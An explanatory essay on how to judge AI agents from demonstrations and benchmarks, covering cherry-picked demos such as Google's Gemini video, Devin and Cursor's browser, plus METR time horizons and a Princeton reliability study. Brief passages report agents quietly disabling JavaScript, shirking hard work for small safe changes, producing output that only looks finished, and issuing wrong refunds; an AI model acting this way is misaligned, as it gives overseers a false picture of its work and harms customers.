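The choice of judges also affects the result. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Claude came first overall, with experts rating its work as good as or better than a person's in 47.6% of comparisons. A shop that cares only about correct figures might rank GPT-5 higher. Using more experts would make the average more precise, but the shop would still have to decide how much slide design matters to it.

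Anyone reporting a score for open-ended work therefore needs to describe who judged it, what the judges looked for and how often they agreed. The same judges should also review some work by people, as METR's maintainers did.

### Ranking agents from noisy judgements

Others reply that a shop choosing between two agents doesn't need every verdict to be right. If experts make independent mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out over many tasks.

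Suppose one agent writes the better report on 60% of tasks, and each expert recognises the better report 82% of the time. The better agent will then win about 56% of comparisons instead of 60%. With the usual risks of error, detecting its lead would take about 470 tasks with one expert each, compared with about 200 if the experts were always right. Having three experts vote on each pair of reports would make the verdict right about 92% of the time, which would reduce the number of tasks to about 280 but require 840 judgements. At an hour per judgement, using one expert per task is cheaper unless new tasks are very expensive to write.

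*GDPval* gives some evidence that averages of disputed judgements can track real differences. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and the scores of OpenAI's leading models rose steadily with each generation. The experts could sometimes guess which company had made a model from its style, but this alone is unlikely to have produced the steady rise.

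Baig and colleagues tested averaging on individual proposals and found that it did not improve agreement. They averaged confident researchers' pre-discussion scores with those of their discussion partners. Agreement with other researchers was 57% for the averaged scores and 59% for the confident researchers' own scores. The test had only 44 comparisons, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Averaging two people's opinions of one proposal is also a much weaker remedy than averaging over hundreds of tasks.

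Averaging reduces only the mistakes that differ from one judge to the next. If every manager at the shop trusts reports with charts more, the agent that draws the most charts will win, and asking more managers will only make its lead look more certain. The shop could test for this by adding charts to some reports without changing their content and checking whether the verdicts change.

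## What a successful demonstration shows

Most people first see an agent in a demonstration, doing a task that somebody else picked. Suppose a salesperson shows the shop's owner an agent handling the water bottle return perfectly. If nothing is faked, the demonstration proves that the agent can do the task, but it is only weak evidence that the agent usually does.

An agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts still has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in a single demonstration. One success therefore rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence, and even that assumes the agent made no other attempts.

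### The best of five attempts

Someone making a video can keep recording until a run succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, because 1 − 0.7⁵ is 0.83. This probability is pass@k for a single task, where k is the number of attempts.

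| True success rate | Success in one attempt | At least one in 5 | At least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | Almost 100% |

Suppose the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 30% or 90%. After watching one attempt succeed, the owner should think there is a 75% chance that the rate is 90%. If the salesperson showed the best of five attempts, that chance rises only from 50% to 55%, because an agent with either success rate would probably have produced a good video.

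Selection can happen without anyone intending it. If 1,000 people each try an agent once, and it succeeds 30% of the time, about 300 will see it succeed. If the 20 most impressed people post recordings, a reader who sees only those may think the agent never fails.

A live demonstration can still mislead if the salesperson chooses the task. Suppose an agent always handles 30% of request types and always fails at the rest. A salesperson who privately tries five types at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then demonstrate it live as many times as anyone asks.

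Prepared data and hidden help make the task easier. Suppose the agent has to find the order, apply the returns policy and file the return, and gets each step right 70% of the time. It will complete the whole task 34% of the time. If the demonstration database contains only one order, the agent can't pick the wrong one, and the rate rises to 49%. If a person also corrects its policy decisions behind the scenes, the rate rises to 70%.

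The salesperson could make the demonstration much more informative by letting the owner choose ten typical returns and showing every attempt. Ten successes out of ten would rule out success rates below 74%.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a video of its new model, Gemini. A person talks to the model while drawing, moving cups and holding up objects, and the model seems to watch and reply in real time. The video is a clear example of a demonstration with prepared inputs, although Gemini was answering questions rather than working as an agent.

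*How it's Made*, which Google's Alexander Chen (2023) published on the day of the release, gives the prompts behind several of the scenes. The prompts were still images and typed text. In one scene, the model appears to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Chen's prompt numbered the cups' positions and gave two worked examples. Each example included pictures of a swap, named the two cups involved and gave the ball's new position. The model then had to work out a third swap.

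The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares other scenes with their prompts. In the video, the model appears to hear a rubber duck squeak and then identifies its material, but it had learned of the squeak from a typed message. The model also seems to invent a geography game when the person asks for an idea, but the actual prompt explained the game and gave examples of a right and a wrong guess.

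According to Android Authority, the video's description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's replies, but this would not have told viewers about the still images or typed hints. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real. The responses may well have been real, but they answered easier questions than viewers thought the model had been asked.

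Chen also wrote that the model "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but he did not report how often. The earlier video had shown a plausible future product as if it already existed. Google later demonstrated a system that did take in speech and live video, described in *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*.

### Devin's first two tasks and the next 18

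In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. A launch video showed Devin completing a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The company also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe how their team at the company Answer.AI tried Devin on real work. Its first task was to copy data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through the account settings and finished in about an hour. This took only a few minutes of the user's time. Devin then built a tool for checking claims about past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, while the user gave instructions from a phone.

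If the team had stopped there, it could have reported two successes out of two. Over the month it tried 20 tasks. Fourteen failed, three were inconclusive and three succeeded, including the first two. On one task, Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not support. On another, a team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it in about 90 minutes.

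Some failures looked like successes at first. Devin produced a web page with a new colour theme that seemed to work. When a team member tried to change the theme, nothing happened, because the colours came from the default settings. A short video of the page would have looked like a successful demonstration.

If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been only 1.6%. The early tasks were probably easier for Devin, and Husain and colleagues describe the first as straightforward. People often start with simple tasks when they try a new tool, so even an honest first impression can be too favourable. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, and some tasks similar to the early successes failed.

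Devin's success rate on these tasks was 15%, close to Cognition's own benchmark figure. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. But a buyer who read the benchmark result would have had a more realistic idea of Devin than one who watched the video.

A second trial of Devin had a similar result. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes a trial at the company Liquid AI, in which ten tasks cost $212. Devin fully completed only the simplest and partly completed another. Four months later, the same tester had also subscribed for personal projects and considered $500 a month a good investment. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, but notes that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. An agent that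 often fails can be worth paying for if somebody checks its work and a failed attempt costs little.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, described a more ambitious experiment in January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. The post included a video of the browser's output and a link to the code. Cursor's chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", in a message that had more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The Decoder called it "a working browser" in the headline of *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*.

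Two days after Lin's post, a programmer tried to compile the code into a program that a computer can run, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. In a post titled *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), the programmer reported that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly and that Cursor had not provided a version known to work. Many readers had taken the video and the description of "meaningful progress" to mean that the browser worked, although Lin's post never said so.

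Cursor soon fixed the code and added instructions. On January 19, the programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a browser that opened real websites (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). The pages were readable and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared near a button on Google's home page.

Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview with the engineer behind the project, reports that JavaScript, the language that makes many web pages interactive, did not work yet and that an agent had switched it off. Lin therefore showed pages that were usable without it. The agents had also used existing software for parts of the browser, including some of the page layout, because Lin had not told them which parts to write themselves.

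Lin said the agents were allowed to leave small errors in the code for a while, because making every version compile would have slowed them down. That may explain why a random version didn't compile, but not why Cursor published the experiment without picking a version that did.

The browser is still good evidence of capability. Oliver Medhurst, a former engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told The Register it was impressive that the browser somewhat worked, but that it was "definitely not a good browser engine" (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*). The number of lines and agents is weak evidence of quality. Willison reported that the programmer who had criticised Cursor later built a small working browser with one agent in three days. Cursor's experiment was a single project, so it can't show how often a week of such work would produce a usable program.

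### Self-driving cars and the "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described a much longer gap between demonstration and product in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and thought the technology was very close to ready. More than ten years later, Waymo was running driverless cars, but Karpathy said that it still had few of them and that they were not yet economical.

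He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does each further nine. He estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

If the shop's agent handles 100 returns a day, it will average ten mistakes a day at a 90% success rate, one a day at 99%, and one every ten days at 99.9%. A demonstration of a single return can hardly distinguish these agents, because even the worst will succeed nine times out of ten.

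Karpathy's rule is rough and may be optimistic. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini described, further testing brought smaller and smaller gains. If that pattern holds for agents, each nine of reliability will take more work than the one before.

A driverless ride can also involve hidden human help. Karpathy said people in remote centres assist the cars more than passengers might expect, though he added that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. A passenger can't tell how often someone intervened remotely.

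Patel raised two objections to the comparison with self-driving cars. He said that driving mistakes can kill people, so companies could release a coding agent with a much higher failure rate. He also said that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy replied that a mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people, and that he was not sure how much of those abilities the new models already provide.

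The comparison fits some jobs better than others. If the refund agent only drafts replies for staff to check, it may be useful with a 90% success rate. If it sends money without approval, the shop will need a much higher rate, such as 99.99%.

### How people generalise from a success

A person who sees an agent succeed has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 kinds of test.

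For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did generalise from a correct answer, they were sometimes wrong. For example, people became more confident in a model's arithmetic after seeing it work out an economic quantity correctly, but it then got a basic sum wrong.

A more capable model can produce worse results if people trust it with the wrong tasks. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users have 100 questions of each kind. They trust the first model only with arithmetic, and it gets all 100 questions right. They assume that the second can do all three kinds, and it gets the 100 single-variable calculus questions wrong, a third of the total.

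To measure how well people's expectations matched real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

In this formula, *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimated chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. The formula represents a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

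GPT-4 scored highest of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much smaller Alpaca scored highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for that is weak because the gap is small, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and people's beliefs were estimated by a trained model. Their examples of individual mistakes are better evidence that a success on one task can mislead people about another. All eight models are now old, and they answered single questions instead of working as agents.

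### Developers who felt faster

Using a tool for months doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression of it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one.

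The developers expected the tools to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were only 16 developers, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* quotes METR's range as 2% to 39%.

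A developer who times a task done with AI still doesn't know how long it would have taken without it, and someone watching a demonstration has the same problem. The shop's owner may be impressed that an agent handled a return in two minutes without knowing how long staff would have taken, or how long they need to check the agent's work.

Becker and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other developers, other projects or later models. The tools have since improved greatly. METR began a new experiment in August 2025. Developers returning from the first experiment needed 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (with a range from 15% less to 9% more).

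METR considers these figures unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) explains that more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who benefited most were probably missing from the results, so the true gain was probably larger. Selection probably made AI look less useful in this study, whereas it makes an agent look better in a demonstration video. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) found people citing METR's update as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

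Later estimates are higher but rely on more assumptions. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven METR employees' tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but the author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used the amount of code written at Anthropic to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to today's tools, but the trial remains good evidence that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

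### Figures on failed AI projects

People who distrust demonstrations often quote high failure rates for AI projects, such as the 95% that they attribute to MIT's NANDA project and a forecast of 40% from the research company Gartner. The description of a talk by Zhou Yu (2026), in *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, also puts the share of agents that fail to reach production at 95%, but it does not define failure or give a source.

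Such figures don't show how often an agent fails at a task. A company may end a project because it costs too much, the lawyers object or nobody needs the product. Suppose the shop builds 20 prototypes and keeps the best. It could report that 95% of its agents never reached production, even if the one it kept handles 99% of returns correctly and several others would have worked nearly as well.

The figures may not count the same thing. An agent can reach production and still bring no profit, and a company can cancel a project after a successful trial. Gartner's figure is also a prediction, not a count of past failures. Before comparing any of these percentages with a demonstration, a reader would need to know what counted as a project or a failure and how long the projects had to succeed.

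### Why demonstrations are still useful

Demonstrations can reveal a new capability before anyone has built a test for it. Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After running Cursor's browser, he wrote that he might have been "off by three years". The browser was poor, but engineers used agents to rewrite very large programs later in 2026, which suggests that he was right to take the demonstration seriously.

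A prototype can also show its makers what to test. Lin said that Cursor built the browser to study how large groups of agents could work together, not for ordinary use. In an early version, all the agents had equal status and used locks to avoid taking the same task. Some held their locks too long, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Even after Cursor replaced the locks, agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans, which solved most of these problems. Any team building a similar system can now test for these problems, which few people would have anticipated.

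One success matters most when the task is dangerous. Suppose an agent can break into a company's network in only 1% of attempts. The agent would be very unreliable as a product, but an attacker who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. A defender has good reason to act after a single successful demonstration, without waiting for a precise success rate. Failed demonstrations are weak evidence of safety, because the same agent has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

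## Whether better models make the problem smaller

Devin completed only three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, but the best agents of late 2026 can do far more. If agents keep improving, they might become much easier to test, because the results of an agent that almost always succeeds vary little from run to run.

### Runs must agree when success is near 100%

Arithmetic supports this hope, because an agent with a high enough average success rate must also be reliable across repeated runs. The chance that five runs of a task all succeed, pass^5, can't be higher than the average success rate or lower than the fifth power of that rate. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33%, as with the erratic refund agent, to 80%, as with the predictable one. At an average of 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%.

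### METR's time horizons

METR has measured how quickly agents are improving using their 50% time horizon, the length of task it predicts an agent will complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

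GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that December. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

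METR's list of estimates ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-generated article, puts that model's 80% horizon at 3 to 4 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

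Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. METR first put the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, but says a correction to its calculations in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

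The estimates of how long people take on the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Its study of code reviews gave only weak evidence on whether that gap was growing. In January, METR published a warning from one of the method's main authors that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

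### What a 1% chance of error does to a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains how horizons can grow so quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes half of all 69-step tasks. If it makes a tenth as many errors, it completes half of all 693-step tasks, and its success rate on 69-step tasks rises to 93%. Testers will therefore see far fewer failures if they keep using the old tasks, but the agent will still fail half the time if they make the tasks ten times as long.

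In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this kind. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need for the task. If *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives a *t* of 0.32*H*, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A company that needs 99% success could therefore use an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours only for tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

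When the 50% horizon doubles in this model, so do the horizons at every other success rate. If horizons double every four months and agents were only ever given the same tasks, their failure rate on short tasks would therefore halve every four months.

### METR's data do not fit a constant failure rate

METR first estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which was 18% of its 50% horizon. Its first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 1 hour 3 minutes for the 80% horizon and 14.5 hours for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 7%. Ord's model predicts a ratio of 32% for both.

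On METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. The table compares Ord's model with a curve of this type drawn through METR's two estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on a curve through METR's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
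| 90% | 2 hours 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |

The two curves agree on the 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 90. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would depend heavily on assumptions such as the choice of curve. METR would also need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if the grader wrongly failed every run on 2% of the short tasks, even a perfect agent couldn't score 99% on them.

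GPT-5's results suggest one reason why the constant-failure-rate model doesn't fit. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, GPT-5 would have succeeded on these between 40% and 63% of the time. Six runs of a task would then all have had the same result at most 7% of the time, but this happened on about two-thirds of tasks.

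Tasks of the same length therefore differ greatly in difficulty. An agent can have a long 50% horizon because it solves many long tasks reliably, yet still fail some short tasks every time. Even if each task had its own constant failure rate, averaging over easy and hard tasks would make the 80% horizon less than a third of the 50% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how a task's difficulty relates to the time a human takes to do it. They fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. An agent that completes 80% of 30-minute tasks should therefore do only slightly better on 2-minute ones. If its failure rate per minute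 of human time were constant, it would complete 98.5% of them.

Forum commenters on *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that some models succeeded more often on METR's 8-to-16-hour tasks than on its 2-to-4-hour tasks. Few of METR's tasks are that long, so chance may explain some of the difference.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from 18% for GPT-5 to 7% for Opus 4.6, but this may not mean that reliability is lagging further behind capability. METR fitted a separate curve to each model, and the steepness of a curve is hard to estimate from so few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that curves with the same steepness for every model made better predictions on 11 of 12 measures. With these curves, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both grow at the same rate. METR's data are therefore good evidence that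 agents have become more reliable on its tasks, but they can't show how rare failures have become on any one kind of work.

### Agents that notice their mistakes

The 37% figure also holds only if an agent never recovers from an error. But a coding agent can run its program, see an error message and correct the code. METR's researchers attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

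Recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task 90% of the time. If it fixes only half of them, it will complete the task 61% of the time. Both agents make errors at the same rate per step, so a test of single steps that ignored recovery could not distinguish them.

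An agent can't fix every mistake. A refund agent can correct a failed search, but it can't easily recover money it sent to a stranger. It may also miss a mistake that produces no error message.

A second agent could check the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues, the reliability engineers, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They warn against calculating a group's reliability by multiplying the figures for each agent. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent, and will still miss 10% if they always miss the same errors.

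### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents became more reliable as they became more capable. They identified four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill. They then devised 12 measures for AI agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Results in newer models |
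|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much the success rate falls when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the request | Most models already did well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Confidence matched success better, but separation improved on only one benchmark |
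| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it does so | Far fewer violations |

The revised 2026 version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, the benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the researchers excluded the faulty ones.

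Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. The agent rated its own confidence after each task. A language model checked the τ-bench trajectories for violations such as issuing wrong refunds or failing to verify the customer's identity.

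Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they note that other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the gap.

### Why constant failure counts as consistent

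To measure whether runs end the same way, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the share of successful runs, *p*, for each task. The score is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The formula divides the variance between runs, *p*(1 − *p*), by its highest possible value, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
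|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 |

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Constant failure also has a practical advantage, since the shop can send those requests to staff.

But a better agent can have lower outcome consistency. Suppose an old agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, so its outcome consistency is 1. A new agent always solves the same 40 and solves each of the others 80% of the time. Almost any shop would prefer the new agent, because the success rate rises from 40% to 88% and pass^5 from 40% to 60%, yet outcome consistency falls to 0.62.

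Agents may therefore have become more dependable even though their consistency scores stayed flat. They may have gone from always failing some tasks to sometimes succeeding, which lowers the score, and from sometimes to always succeeding at others, which raises it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways, but smaller models may also score well partly because there are more tasks they always fail.

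Five runs also make erratic agents look somewhat better than they are. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes four or all five end the same way, so its score will average 0.2.

The outcome consistency figures in an earlier preprint of the study were calculated incorrectly. Four readers found the mistake, which was corrected in the revised version, but the acknowledgement of their help doesn't include how much the results changed. Anyone quoting consistency figures from the study should therefore use the revised version.

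### Confidence, rules and rewording

Agents, especially those using Anthropic's models, became better calibrated. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But it can still be of little help to someone deciding which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

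Rabanser and colleagues measured this second ability by taking pairs of tasks, one that the agent completed and one that it failed, and counting how often the agent was more confident about the one it completed. Newer models generally did better on τ-bench but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse. A shop that wanted to send only doubtful refunds to staff would need this ability more than calibration.

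The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. These results are encouraging for the refund agent, but each model had only 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each), far too few to measure a failure that occurs once in 10,000 returns. The language model that judged the violations could also have made mistakes.

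Many models coped well when a tool timed out or database fields were renamed, but did worse when a request was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails when the customer says "end my plan". The newest models showed modest gains.

They measured this by dividing the success rate on reworded requests by the rate on the original ones and capping the result at 1. The measure can miss some sensitivity to wording. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the agent would still score 1. The measure could also count a correct response as a failure if GPT-4o changed the meaning of a request while rewording it, as happened with some requests in the tests by Terragni's group.

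### How much the overall score can show

The overall score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. They acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective.

These choices make large gains harder to see. Resistance to tool faults and format changes makes up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models already scored close to the maximum on it. Another two-ninths depends on whether an agent follows similar steps and uses similar resources each time. A shop may care about unpredictable costs, but its customers won't notice whether the agent looked up the policy or the order first. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied steps can be useful in creative work, and suggest leaving that measure out where it doesn't suit the job.

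A reliability score of 0.8 doesn't mean that an agent works 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues say they can't yet calculate reliability the way other engineers do, because people haven't agreed on what counts as an agent's failure or what conditions it should handle. They describe their measures as a practical starting point.

The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might have given different results. Running models at temperature zero may also have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The slow rise in the overall score is good evidence that accuracy can improve much faster than some other useful properties, but weaker evidence that a company would see little improvement if it replaced a 2024 model with a 2026 model for the same job.

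### Whether reliability is redundant with capability

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. An agent can also be accurate on a benchmark's exact wording and much worse on other wordings.

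Their reply is a good reason to keep measuring reliability separately, but it doesn't show that better models leave the problem unchanged for a particular job. If the shop's agent handles only simple returns, a more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes and vary less. The shop may then use the new model for disputes with suppliers, which it would never have given to the old one, and see mistakes and varying behaviour again.

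Work at the edge of what agents can do is still easy to find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
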